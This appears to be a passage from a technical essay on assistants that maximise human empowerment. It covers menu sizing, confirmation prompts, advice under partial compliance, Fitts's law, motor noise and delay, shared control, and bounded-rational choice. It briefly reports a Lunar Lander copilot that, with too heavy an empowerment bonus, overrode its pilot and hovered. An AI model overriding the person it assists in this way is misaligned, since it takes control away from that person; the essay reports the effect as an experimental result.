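A longer menu raises the first term and makes the last one more negative. The two effects balance where $1/k = \zeta/(A+k)$, which gives the best menu size:

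$$k^* = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With ζ = 2, the best menu has about 6 options for a person with β = 2 and about 54 for a person with β = 4. An assistant that mistakes one person for the other gives them the wrong menu:

| Person | Menu of 6 | Menu of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | picks the right option 60% of the time; 1.09 bits | 12%; −0.31 bits |
| β = 4 | 92%; 2.33 bits | 51%; 3.80 bits |

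We can derive the loss for any menu size. With ζ = 2, the best size is $k^* = A$, and subtracting $W(k)$ from $W(A)$ leaves

$$\text{loss} = \log_2 \frac{(A+k)^2}{4Ak}$$

These losses are calculated from Heitzig and Potham's formula, not measured in people. Swapping $A$ and $k$ doesn't change the loss, so a menu that is nine times too long loses exactly as much as one that is nine times too short, about 1.5 bits. The two losses in the table, 1.40 and 1.47 bits, differ only because menu lengths are whole numbers. Almost any error in β changes the length of the menu, but small errors cause little loss. A menu of twice or half the best length loses only 0.17 bits.

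The formula produces an oddly long menu for the better chooser. They could get what they want 92% of the time from six options, but the assistant gives them 54, from which they pick wrongly about half the time. This happens to every good chooser when ζ = 2, because the assistant keeps lengthening the menu until their success rate falls to about a half. With ζ = 3, the menu would be half as long and the success rate about two-thirds. The designer's choice of ζ can therefore change the menu as much as a sizeable error about the person's skill.

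The loss formula counts the two errors equally, but people would experience them differently. Someone with β = 2 who faces 54 options gets the wrong thing almost nine times in ten. They will probably complain, so the assistant can see that something is wrong. Someone with β = 4 who gets six options nearly always picks the one they want of the six. Their choices don't reveal that 48 other options are missing, so the assistant's mistake can last indefinitely.

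An experiment on restricted choice is consistent with this, though it measured feelings and accuracy, not empowerment. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people watch simulated delivery drones and, when one got into trouble, choose within seven seconds how to save it. The screen always showed six actions, but depending on the group, people could select six, four, two or only one. People with a single action felt less autonomous than everyone else, and the gap widened over the ten rounds. They also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. Cutting six actions to two had no comparable effect on felt autonomy, even though people could see the greyed-out actions. This may be because the restriction took away nothing useful, since the action that saved the drone was always available except in the last round, which nobody could win.

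*A High-Speed Visual BCI Based on Hybrid Frequency–Phase–Space Encoding* gives better evidence that the best number of options differs between people. Its 15 participants selected targets on a screen through a brain–computer interface. On average, the information rate rose as the number of targets went from 40 to 80, then fell steadily up to 200. But 80 was best for only eight people, while four did best with 120 and three with 160. Giving everyone 80 targets would therefore have lowered the rate for the other seven. These are real measurements in bits, but many of the errors came from decoding brain signals, and the study didn't test the Boltzmann rule.

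An assistant could also find the best menu of choices by trial, without a model of the person's skill. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 1,600 people who played a game about stopping a wildfire. At each step, an AI scored the burning squares and let the player choose only among those that scored close to the best. The researchers tried many settings for how close the score had to be. At the best setting, players did 29.65% better than players with a free choice and 2.31% better than the AI alone.

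Those two percentages are a reason for caution about tuning an empowering assistant this way. Letting the AI play alone is equivalent to offering the player only one option, so removing the player's choice entirely would have lowered the score by only about 2%. Every player had the same goal, and the AI hid squares it judged bad for that goal. In Heitzig and Potham's problem, however, any option the assistant leaves out might be one the person wanted.

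### How often to ask for confirmation

A mistake rate also affects whether an assistant should act on an order straight away. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who wants the assistant to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The assistant commits itself to acting once the person has given the order and confirmed it $k-1$ times in a row. If any confirmation fails to match, they start again. All $k$ answers are right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^k$ and all are wrong with probability $\varepsilon^k$. If each answer takes one step, and each step of delay multiplies the value of success by γ, the person's capability for either goal is

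$$C = \frac{\gamma^k (1-\varepsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma^k\left(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k - \varepsilon^k\right)}$$

The denominator accounts for the rounds that end in a mismatch and start over. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives these values:

| Mistake rate | Acts at once ($k=1$) | Asks once ($k=2$) | Asks twice ($k=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.969 |
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| 30% | 0.693 | 0.816 | 0.856 |
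| 50% | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.445 |

If the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, the assistant should ask for confirmation once. This cuts the share of wrong results from 10% to about 1.2%, because the person has to make the same mistake twice in a row. At 30%, the assistant should ask twice. At 50%, the answers carry no information, so asking only wastes time and the assistant should act at once, as it should for someone who almost never errs. An observer who sees an assistant obey without question therefore can't tell which of these two people it assumes it is helping.

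In this example, overestimating the person does more harm than underestimating them. If the assistant assumes perfect answers and the true mistake rate is 10%, it never asks, and the person loses 0.23 bits of goal-attainment power (with ζ = 2). If it assumes 30% and the truth is 1%, it asks two unnecessary questions, and the person loses 0.03 bits. The second loss is so small only because each question reduces the value of success by 1%. For somebody who types with their eyes, one more question might be a burden. If each question reduces the value of success by 10%, acting at once is better than asking first, even at a mistake rate of 10% (0.81 against 0.77). The assistant therefore has to know how much effort an answer takes as well as how often it is wrong.

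The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. A person who believes that "archive" means "delete" will confirm the wrong order every time. If all of the 10% were misunderstandings of this kind, asking once would lower the person's capability slightly, from 0.891 to 0.882. Explaining what the order will do would help more.

Heitzig and Potham write that an assistant that maximises channel capacity would have no reason to ask "are you sure?", since it doesn't take human mistakes into account. This is true of bad choices, but slips of the hand lower capacity, and asking for confirmation makes them rarer. With two options, cutting the slip rate from 10% to 1.2% raises capacity from 0.53 to 0.90 bits. Whether the assistant asks can therefore depend on whether its designer classed the person's mistakes as slips or as bad choices.

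### Advice the person may not follow

In the examples so far, the person acts once and the assistant does the rest. But help often involves several steps, and an early step may be good only if the person also takes the next one. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a minimal example. At a first fork, going left ends the journey with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second fork, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. Without help, an inexperienced user goes left at the first fork and earns 0.5. At the second fork, they would pick at random.

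The best route is right and then right again. Suppose the assistant suggests it, and the user follows each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. At the second fork they go right with probability $\alpha + (1-\alpha)/2$, which makes that fork worth α on average. They reach it with probability α, so their expected reward is

$$\alpha \cdot \alpha + (1-\alpha)\cdot 0.5 = \alpha^2 + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}$$

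This exceeds 0.5 only if α is above one half. At α = 0.25, the advice lowers the user's reward to 0.44, because the user sometimes leaves the safe route on that advice and then doesn't get through the second fork.

An assistant that assumes α = 0.9 expects a reward of 0.86 from this advice. If α is actually 0.25, the user ends up 0.06 worse off than with no help. If the assistant assumes 0.25 and α is actually 0.9, it recommends the safe route and the user misses out on 0.36. Underestimating α loses more reward in this example, but in Dieckow and Murena's grid-world navigation simulations, performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions. They tested only simulated users and measured reward, not empowerment.

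The trap is worse for an assistant that maximises ordinary empowerment. The second fork has two possible ends, so its empowerment is 1 bit, while the safe route has one end and zero empowerment. The assistant would steer the user towards the second fork whatever the value of α, even if they could not tell which way to turn there. Goal-attainment power ranks the safe route higher for such a user. If each end is a possible goal and ζ = 2, the power of someone who picks at random is −1 bit at the second fork and zero at the safe end.

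Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study the general problem, in which a person follows advice with some probability and otherwise keeps to their habits. They prove that the best advice stays the same over ranges of that probability and changes only at breakpoints, as the choice of panel did at 0.37. They also prove that advice designed for perfect compliance can be arbitrarily worse than no advice at every level of compliance below perfect. As evidence that compliance can be low in practice, they cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode an algorithm's recommendations 71% of the time.

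How accurately the assistant must know how often a person follows its advice depends on what the person does when they ignore it. In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's simulations, an operator gets advice on when to repair a machine that wears out. If the operator would otherwise never repair it, advice that assumes perfect compliance is best only when they follow it at least 88% of the time. Below that, it can lose up to 13% of the achievable return. If the operator would otherwise repair the machine once it has broken down, the same advice stays within 0.5% of the best down to 35% compliance. Similarly, in a simulated medical case, the plan for perfect compliance remains the best advice down to 82% compliance if the default is always a low dose, and down to 20% if it is always a high one. The losses are simulated, but they show that a capability model needs to include the person's habits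 as well as how often they take advice.

The probability of acceptance can also depend on the suggestion. In the model of *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), the further a proposal departs from the current state, the larger the improvement it must offer before the person is likely to accept it. An assistant that learned someone's acceptance rate from small suggestions would overestimate the rate for large ones. Acceptance can also fall as suggestions accumulate. Dieckow and Murena simulated users who became less receptive with each suggestion, and let the assistant stay silent. The assistant saved its suggestions for the places where a wrong turn mattered most.

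## Motor noise, precision and reaction time

The slip rates in the control-panel example were given in advance. A real person's slip rate depends on how small the control is, how far away it is and how rushed they are. Their reaction time also limits how soon they can correct a mistake. An estimator has to turn these bodily limits into probabilities of outcomes.

### Fitts's law

Psychologists have measured aiming in bits since the 1950s. Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, had 16 students tap two metal plates in turn with a stylus, scoring as many hits as they could in 15 seconds. Fitts defined the difficulty of each movement as $\log_2(2A/W)$ bits, where $A$ is the distance between the plates and $W$ is their width, so doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit. The easiest taps (1 bit) took 0.18 seconds and the hardest (7 bits) took 0.73.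 Difficulty divided by time was between 9.4 and 11.5 bits per second in 15 of the 16 combinations of width and distance, and 5.6 in the easiest. A stylus sixteen times as heavy slowed people only slightly. Fitts concluded that speed was limited mainly by how much control a movement needs, not by muscle strength.

Researchers now usually write Fitts's law as

$$\text{movement time} = a + b \log_2\!\left(\frac{A}{W} + 1\right)$$

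where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the person and the device. To compare people who take different risks, they replace $W$ with an effective width, 4.133 times the standard deviation of where the person actually clicks, and divide the resulting difficulty by the time. This gives the throughput. The odd factor is $\sqrt{2\pi e}$, which makes the logarithm of the effective width equal to the entropy of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) aiming error. Throughput is therefore roughly the rate at which clicks carry information about where the person meant to click, at least along the direction of movement.

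Yamanaka and MacKenzie (2026), in *Normalizing Speed-accuracy Biases in 2D Pointing Tasks*, measured an average throughput of 4.9 bits per second in 342 people using a mouse. This is lower than Fitts's figures partly because throughput is defined differently. Fitts's hardest taps come to 9.6 bits per second by his formula and 8.2 by the newer one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the different device and task, and from the correction for where people actually click.

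When told to avoid errors, people missed 1.3% of targets and took 864 milliseconds per target. When told to be quick, the same people missed 7.7% and took 720 milliseconds. Their throughput differed by only about 5%. An assistant that measured someone's slip rate when they were unhurried could therefore be wrong by a factor of six when they are rushing, even though their underlying ability hasn't changed.

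Two pointing methods can also have similar throughput but very different error rates. In *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing*, Dastgheib and Pourmahdian (2026) had 69 people point with an ordinary mouse and with one whose cursor imitated an eye tracker by jittering, lagging by about a tenth of a second and freezing during fast movements. Throughput fell only from 5.17 to 4.73 bits per second, but errors rose from 1.8% to 19.1%. On the eight-control panel, with evenly spread slips, those error rates would give 2.82 and 1.76 bits per selection. The jitter and lag may not explain the whole increase in errors, because people clicked to select with the ordinary mouse but rested the cursor on a target for half a second with the altered one. Nearly all errors were misses with the ordinary mouse and unintended selections with the altered one.

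There may be a similar limit on everything people do. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister that put typing, movement, perception and memory at around 10 bits per second. The survey counted only differences that change the result, so hitting a key harder adds nothing if the same letter appears. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the figure is contested, and speech alone carries about 39 bits per second. Both figures are far below what many simulations allow. An interface that accepts one of six actions fifty times a second allows 129 bits per second, and an estimator that treats every sequence as available assumes the person could choose each of those actions separately.

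### What noise costs in bits

Suppose a person sets a slider, and their hand adds a Gaussian error to the position they aim for. If $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the positions they aim for and $\sigma_N$ is the standard deviation of the error, the capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_N^2}\right)$$

The fraction is the signal-to-noise ratio. With aims spread by 8 cm and an error of 1 cm, capacity is 3.01 bits. Doubling the error to 2 cm lowers it to 2.04 bits, and the loss is always about 1 bit when the error is small compared with the spread of aims. When the error is already as large as the spread, doubling it lowers capacity by less, from 0.50 to 0.16 bits.

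An assistant that assumes half the true noise everywhere therefore overestimates a precise slider by about a bit. When it compares two such sliders, the errors nearly cancel. But it overestimates a joystick with two independent axes by about a bit per axis, so underestimating noise biases it towards controls with more dimensions. Suppose the person's error is 1 cm on the slider and 4 cm on each axis of the joystick, with the same spread of aims. The slider gives 3.01 bits and the joystick gives 2.32. If the assistant halves both errors, it calculates 4.00 bits for the slider and 4.09 for the joystick, so it installs the joystick and leaves the person with 0.69 bits less than the slider would have given.

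This formula also applies to whole sequences of actions. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, show that when actions are small and the noise is Gaussian, empowerment is the capacity of several such channels side by side. In bits,

$$\mathcal{E} = \max \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2(1 + \rho_i\,\sigma_i)$$

where $\rho_i$ measures how strongly the state responds to actions in direction $i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the share of a fixed total effort that goes into that direction. The maximum puts most of the effort where the response is strongest. This makes empowerment much easier to compute in a continuous world, but the noise in the formula doesn't depend on how hard the agent pushes.

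### Stronger commands are noisier

*Signal-dependent noise determines motor planning* (Harris and Wolpert, 1998) proposed that the noise in the nervous system's commands to the muscles grows with the size of the command, and that people move so as to land as precisely as possible despite it. *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning* explains that if the noise didn't grow, the quickest way to reach a target would be to accelerate at full force and then brake at full force. People instead move smoothly. Harris and Wolpert's theory predicts the paths of eye and arm movements. It also predicts the trade-off between speed and accuracy in Fitts's law, since faster movements need stronger, noisier commands.

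A common version of the assumption, which *Modeling Inter-trial Variability of Saccade Trajectories* uses for eye movements, makes the standard deviation of the noise a fixed percentage of the command. Suppose it is 5%, and that two levels of force count as distinguishable if their ranges, each extending two standard deviations either way, don't overlap. Each level must then be about 22% stronger than the one below it. Doubling the strongest force the person can use adds only three or four levels, whereas with constant noise it would double the number of levels. An estimator that assumes constant noise therefore overestimates the benefit of letting someone push harder.

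An equal-noise estimator can also undervalue useful help. Suppose someone is guiding a 2 kg tool, which takes about 20 newtons to hold up, and their force again varies by 5%, or 1 newton. If the forces they use to aim the tool have a standard deviation of 2 newtons, the capacity is 1.16 bits. A robot that carried three-quarters of the weight would cut the noise to 0.25 newtons and raise the capacity to 3.01 bits. The estimator would show no gain, because the tool can move to the same places as before.

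The 5% is only an illustration, and inaccurate movement has causes besides command noise. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling* combined a detailed simulation of the body with brain recordings from monkeys reaching for large and small targets, and found evidence that variation in planning the movement also contributes to the speed-accuracy trade-off. Carrying the tool's weight might not reduce the inaccuracy that comes from planning.

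### Reaction delay and unstable tasks

In a task where nothing moves unless the person moves it, delay mainly slows the person down. If a movement carries 3 bits and takes 0.6 seconds, the person produces 5 bits per second. Waiting another 0.4 seconds before each movement lowers this to 3 bits per second but doesn't make the movements less precise. A model can match a person's precision and still get this delay wrong. *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour* (2025) describes a simulated pointer that matched the slope $b$ of a human user's Fitts's law but had a smaller constant $a$. Over a short horizon, an estimator based on that pointer would count movements the person doesn't have time to finish.

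Delay does more harm when mistakes grow by themselves. If an error grows at rate $\lambda$, then after a delay $\tau$ it is

$$e(\tau) = e(0)\,e^{\lambda\tau}$$

and the person can only start to correct it then. When the noise is small, this costs $\log_2 e^{\lambda\tau}$, or about $1.44\,\lambda\tau$ bits of precision, if the range of outcomes the person can aim for stays the same.

Balancing a stick on the palm is a familiar example. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that whatever strategy the brain uses, the worst-case amplification of sensory noise is at least $e^{\lambda\tau}$. Short sticks fall faster, so $\lambda$ is higher and they are harder to balance. We can calculate the minimum amplification from their formula, ignoring the mass of the stick, which hardly matters:

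| Delay | Stick of 1.5 m | Stick of 37.5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.3 s | 2.6 times | 6.5 times |
| 0.5 s | 4.8 times | 22.9 times |

Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay. If a machine adds another 0.2 seconds, the minimum amplification nearly doubles for the long stick and more than triples for the short one. If the person can see only a point a third of the way up the long stick, the minimum amplification at a 0.3-second delay rises from 2.6 to about 15. These are theoretical limits, but anyone can check the direction of the effects with an extendable pointer.

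An estimator that ignores delay can show instability raising a person's empowerment when it actually lowers it. Empowerment is high where small actions have large effects later, which is often true of unstable states. For a simulated pendulum, it peaks when the pendulum is balanced upright, and so does the variance score of Du and colleagues. That peak makes sense for a controller that reacts at once, and the controller that Tiomkin and colleagues built does balance the pendulum. But a person reacts with a delay. Between the two sticks, the growth rate doubles from 3.1 to 6.3 per second, so after one second the same early push has about 23 times the effect on the less stable stick. This adds about 4.5 bits of estimated empowerment if the noise in the outcome stays small and constant, even though the person is much more likely to drop that stick.

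### Noise and delay in shared control

People who steer robots remotely face their own delay and the machine's. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) divides the machine's delay into the time spent sending the command, processing it, moving the robot's body and returning the video. It recommends measuring the time from the command to the actual movement, because computation time alone can be misleading. In its simulated tests, operators moved to targets of 2, 4 and 8 cm while the researchers added latency. The operators lost time overshooting, waiting for the picture to catch up and reversing.

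*Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes how some shared-control systems compensate for delay by projecting old measurements forward to the robot's current time. This corrects the machine's estimate of the scene but doesn't make the person react sooner. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) uses brain recordings to find the delay at which operators begin to perceive a lag. *A Bilateral Teleoperation Framework for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that careful design could not eliminate errors from latency and human variability, but that simple constraints suited to the task made the robot less sensitive to them. These studies concern control and task performance, not empowerment.

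A common way to share control is to take a weighted average of the two commands. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, write it as

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{person}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{machine}}$$

The Gaussian formula shows when this helps. In the slider example, aims are spread by 8 cm and the hand error is 1 cm. With an outside disturbance of 1 cm, such as vibration, capacity without the machine is 2.52 bits. If $\alpha$ is one half and the machine's command is constant, the person's signal and hand error both halve but the vibration doesn't, so capacity falls to 1.89 bits. If the machine instead uses its half of the control to cancel the vibration exactly, capacity rises to 3.01 bits. A person can therefore gain influence over where a device ends up despite having less direct control over it.

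### The Lunar Lander tests

Du and colleagues tested a shared-control assistant on a task that requires precision and quick reactions. In the video game Lunar Lander, a pilot fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The assistant, or copilot, observed the craft's motion and the pilot's last 20 inputs but not the flags. It replaced an input only if it estimated that the input was clearly worse than the best alternative. It learned from a reward for landing in the right place, and one version also received an empowerment bonus, the variance score from ten random runs.

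The researchers first made four faulty simulated pilots from a program that landed 58.2% of the time by itself. The noisy pilot took a wrong action 30% of the time. The laggy pilot repeated its previous action with probability 0.85 at each step, so it typically held an action for six or seven steps. Another pilot did nothing, and the last moved only sideways. The table gives the percentage of successful landings with the best copilot for each pilot, averaged over ten repetitions of 100 attempts:

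| Pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| No input | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Sideways only | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus made the biggest difference to the noisy pilot, which landed less often with the ordinary copilot than alone. It made no real difference to the laggy pilot. Both pilots' faults are cruder than human ones. The noisy pilot's error rate didn't depend on how hard it was thrusting, and when the laggy pilot changed its action, it responded to the craft's current state rather than its state 0.3 seconds earlier.

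In the user study, 20 people practised for 25 attempts and then flew 50 with each copilot. Half the participants started with one copilot and half with the other. Both copilots had already trained with the laggy pilot for 500 attempts, and they kept learning with each participant. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot had the bonus and 17% when it didn't, a statistically significant difference. The comparison is between two copilots, so it doesn't show how well people would have landed alone.

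Participants also rated each copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The p-values are corrected for the number of questions:

| Statement | Without bonus | With bonus | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | 3.6 | 4.7 | 0.175 |
| It often overrode useful controls | 5.35 | 4.5 | 0.371 |
| It gave too little assistance | 3.45 | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| It gave too much assistance | 3.95 | 3.15 | 0.84 |
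| It improved over time | 5.75 | 6.25 | 0.672 |
| It made parts of the task easier | 5.55 | 6.4 | 0.007 |
| It increased my performance | 5.6 | 6.4 | 0.21 |

Only the answer about making parts of the task easier differed reliably. When asked directly, people leaned towards the copilot with the bonus (4.9 on average), and the most common answer was the strongest preference for it. Their comments suggest that it kept the craft steadier but gave them less control over the side thrusters. The study measured landings and opinions, so it doesn't show whether people's influence, measured in bits, increased.

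The bonus was calculated from the same kind of random runs for every pilot, without modelling anyone's lag or noise. It still helped, which suggests that an empowerment estimate doesn't always need an accurate model of the person's body. One reason is probably that slowing and steadying the craft helps almost every pilot, so a better model of the pilot would often have led to the same assistance. A craft that drifts at 2 metres per second travels 60 cm during a 0.3-second reaction, while one that drifts at half a metre per second travels 15 cm.

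The copilot also had a more accurate source of information about the pilot, the landing reward. It trained with each pilot in control, so the pilot's lag and noise affected how often it earned that reward. Du and colleagues didn't test the bonus without the reward, or compare it with a bonus whose simulated runs imitated the pilot, so we don't know how much a better model of the pilot would have helped.

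The landing reward also limited the bonus's influence. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, probably because a craft can reach many places from the air but not from the ground. The size of the empowerment estimate therefore matters as well as the ranking. If an assistant mistakenly doubles every empowerment score, its ranking of states by empowerment stays the same, but the bonus counts for twice as much relative to the landing reward.

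## Limited information processing as a model of human choice

Someone who carries out every action exactly as intended can still choose badly, because comparing options takes time and attention. The Boltzmann rule describes such choices but doesn't explain them. One explanation is that people start from a default, such as a habit, and that any departure from it takes effort. This effort can be measured in bits, like empowerment, so both can go into the same calculation.

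### The cost of departing from a default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model a decision as a change of probabilities. Write $p_0(a)$ for the probability that a person would pick option $a$ before considering what the options are worth, and $p(a)$ for the probability afterwards. The effort is proportional to the divergence between the two:

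$$D(p\,\|\,p_0) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

This is zero if the person does what they would have done anyway. Dividing it by $\ln 2$, about 0.69, converts it to bits. Someone who becomes certain to pick an option they would pick by default one time in eight has used 3 bits. Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from assumptions about effort. Narrowing the options down to a less probable set takes more effort, and narrowing in two stages (a floor of the building, then a room on it) takes the same total effort as going straight to the room.

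The person then maximises expected value minus the cost of the information:

$$\sum_a p(a)V(a) - \frac{1}{\beta} D(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ now has a meaning, since $1/\beta$ is the price of information. To find the best $p$, define

$$p^*(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta V(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b p_0(b)\,e^{\beta V(b)}$$

Solving this for $V(a)$ and substituting it into the quantity to be maximised gives

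$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta} D(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $p$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice rule is $p^*$, which is the default $p_0$ multiplied by $\exp(\beta \times \text{value})$ and rescaled to add up to 1. If the default is uniform, $p_0$ cancels and the Boltzmann rule remains. A person with $\beta = 0$ follows their habits, which means choosing uniformly at random only if the default is uniform.

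Suppose a commuter usually takes the main road but would do better today on the canal path:

| | Main road | Side street | Canal path | Bits spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value today | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Default | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| β = 1 | 35.3% | 27.4% | 37.3% | 0.48 |
| β = 3 | 1.6% | 8.9% | 89.5% | 2.64 |
| β = 1, uniform default | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 0.38 |
| β = 3, uniform default | 0.2% | 4.7% | 95.0% | 1.29 |

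At β = 1, the penalty for processing one bit is 0.69 units of value, and the commuter processes about half a bit. At β = 3, the penalty falls to 0.23 units, and they process more than five times as much. At β = 1, an estimator that ignored the commuter's habit would predict the canal path 66.5% of the time, when the true figure is 37.3%. The error is much smaller at β = 3, so knowing someone's habits matters most when they are distracted or have little at stake.

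Ortega and Braun argue that a person need not solve this optimisation problem, which is harder than the original one. They can look at options at random, keep the best so far and stop when their time runs out, and $\beta$ then acts roughly as the number of looks. If the commuter thinks of 20 routes drawn from the default, they find the canal path 88% of the time, close to the figure for $\beta = 3$. The match is worse for a few looks. With four draws, the commuter chooses the canal path 34% of the time and the side street 42%, but with this default and these values the formula gives the side street at most about 27% for any $\beta$.

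The economist Christopher Sims developed a similar model called rational inattention. *On the solution of the variational optimisation in the rational inattention framework* (Hashimzade, 2018) explains that Sims limits the mutual information between the state of the world and the person's action. The default is then the person's own average behaviour across situations, instead of something fixed in advance. If roadworks make the canal path best for months, Sims's commuter comes to take it by default, and doing so no longer uses up their limited capacity to process information. An assistant that kept using the old default would underestimate what the commuter can do.

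*Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) credits Matějka and McKay with showing in 2015 that Sims's problem leads to the same formula, with average behaviour as the default. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) points out that some options can have an average probability of zero and so drop out of consideration. If the default were fixed, an option that started at zero would stay there however high β was. In Sims's version, it can be considered again when information becomes easier to process, because the person's average behaviour changes too.

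The formula also makes habits hard to distinguish from preferences. The commuter's default favours the main road over the canal path by seven to one. At β = 1, someone with no habits would make exactly the same choices if, relative to the canal path, they liked the main road 1.95 units more and the side street 0.69 units more than this commuter does. To separate habits from preferences, an assistant needs to see the same person under different time pressure or stakes, or know their habits from another source.

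### Putting the limit into an empowerment estimate

Empowerment researchers have mostly limited how many plans an agent can hold, not how well it chooses among them. *Impoverished Empowerment* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2011) studies a simulated agent that can move in four directions. The agent has 64 possible three-move sequences, but these lead to only 16 different squares, so it can forget 48 sequences and keep its full 4 bits of empowerment. If it can keep only 12 sequences, its empowerment falls to 3.58 bits.

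To decide which sequences to keep, the method first calculates the empowerment-maximising distribution over all of them. It then sorts sequences with similar outcomes into as many groups as the agent can remember and keeps one sequence from each group. Repeating this lets the agent build long plans from short ones. If it keeps 16 sequences after each round of five moves, it examines 33,792 sequences instead of about a billion to plan 15 moves ahead.

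Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, later presented the limit as a form of bounded rationality. In one of their examples, an agent keeps four of the 4,096 possible six-move sequences, usually ones that end in squares no other sequence reaches. When the agent in the earlier study had to drop four of its 16 sequences, it dropped the ones to the squares with the most routes to them, whereas people probably forget the obscure route first. The method finds a good set of plans for an agent with a small memory, but an assistant that used it to model a resident might count an awkward route to the attic among the resident's options and leave out the kitchen. When slight noise gave each move a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, the agent tended to keep plans that ended far apart, because neighbouring destinations were easy to confuse.

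Ortega and Braun's cost can go into the estimate more directly. Suppose the person has a goal $G$, takes one action $A$, and the world ends up in state $S$. The goal affects the outcome only through the action, so

$$I(G;S) \;\le\; I(G;A) \;\le\; \text{average bits spent on choosing}$$

The last step holds for any default that doesn't depend on the goal. So goal revelation, the information the outcome carries about what the person wanted, can't exceed the effort they put into the choice, however many options the assistant opens up.

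Suppose a person in the hall with four good doors has β = 3 and a uniform default, and values the room they want at 1 and the others at 0. They process 1.24 bits in choosing, and the room they enter reveals the same amount about their goal, although their empowerment is 2 bits. With a hundred doors, empowerment rises to 6.64 bits but goal revelation falls to 0.48. The processing needed to pick one door in a hundred with certainty would lose this person about 1.5 units of value, more than the room is worth to them, so they do little of it. Goal revelation peaks at 1.45 bits with nine doors, whereas an assistant using the earlier menu formula with ζ = 2 would offer 19. Both results follow from the same choice rule, so they differ only because the assistant is maximising different things.

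Goal-attainment power can use the rule too, but Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model mixes the habit in with a given probability, whereas Ortega and Braun multiply by it. Suppose the canal path becomes worth 10 units to the commuter with β = 1. Under the multiplied version, they take it 99.9% of the time. If they instead follow the habit three times in ten, whatever is at stake, they take it at most 73% of the time. An assistant that confuses the two versions will therefore misjudge people most when the stakes are high. Mixing suits absent-minded lapses, such as driving to the old office on the first day of a new job, while multiplying suits habits that people drop when it matters.

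### Duplicate options

A uniform default has to be defined over a particular set of options, which causes the problem that Pitis described with doors to the same room. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this on people in *LESS is More*. They showed online participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle and asked them to choose a path to a goal. One group chose between two mirror-image paths, and 47.5% went left. A third path ran through the obstacle, to catch anyone who hadn't read the instructions. Another group of 37 people saw the same paths and two more on the right, of the same length and with the same number of turns.

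If the right-hand paths are all equally good, the Boltzmann rule predicts that adding them will cut the share going left to 23%. In fact, 41% went left. Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to divide each path's weight by the number of paths like it:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi,\xi')}$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the value of path $\xi$, and $s$ measures how similar two paths are. Exact duplicates count as one option and split its share, so this model predicts that 47.5% of people will still go left. The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from this one, though with 37 people the true share could be from about 25% to 57%. Neither model predicted that people would prefer one of the three right-hand paths.

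The remedy amounts to changing the default $p_0$ from an even spread over paths to one that gives half to the left and a sixth to each path on the right. This fits well with empowerment, which also counts duplicates once. Rational inattention has some of the same flexibility. *Identification and Estimation of A Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2020) notes that choice probabilities under rational inattention look like the Boltzmann rule's but don't have to obey Luce's condition, under which the odds between two options don't depend on the other options available.

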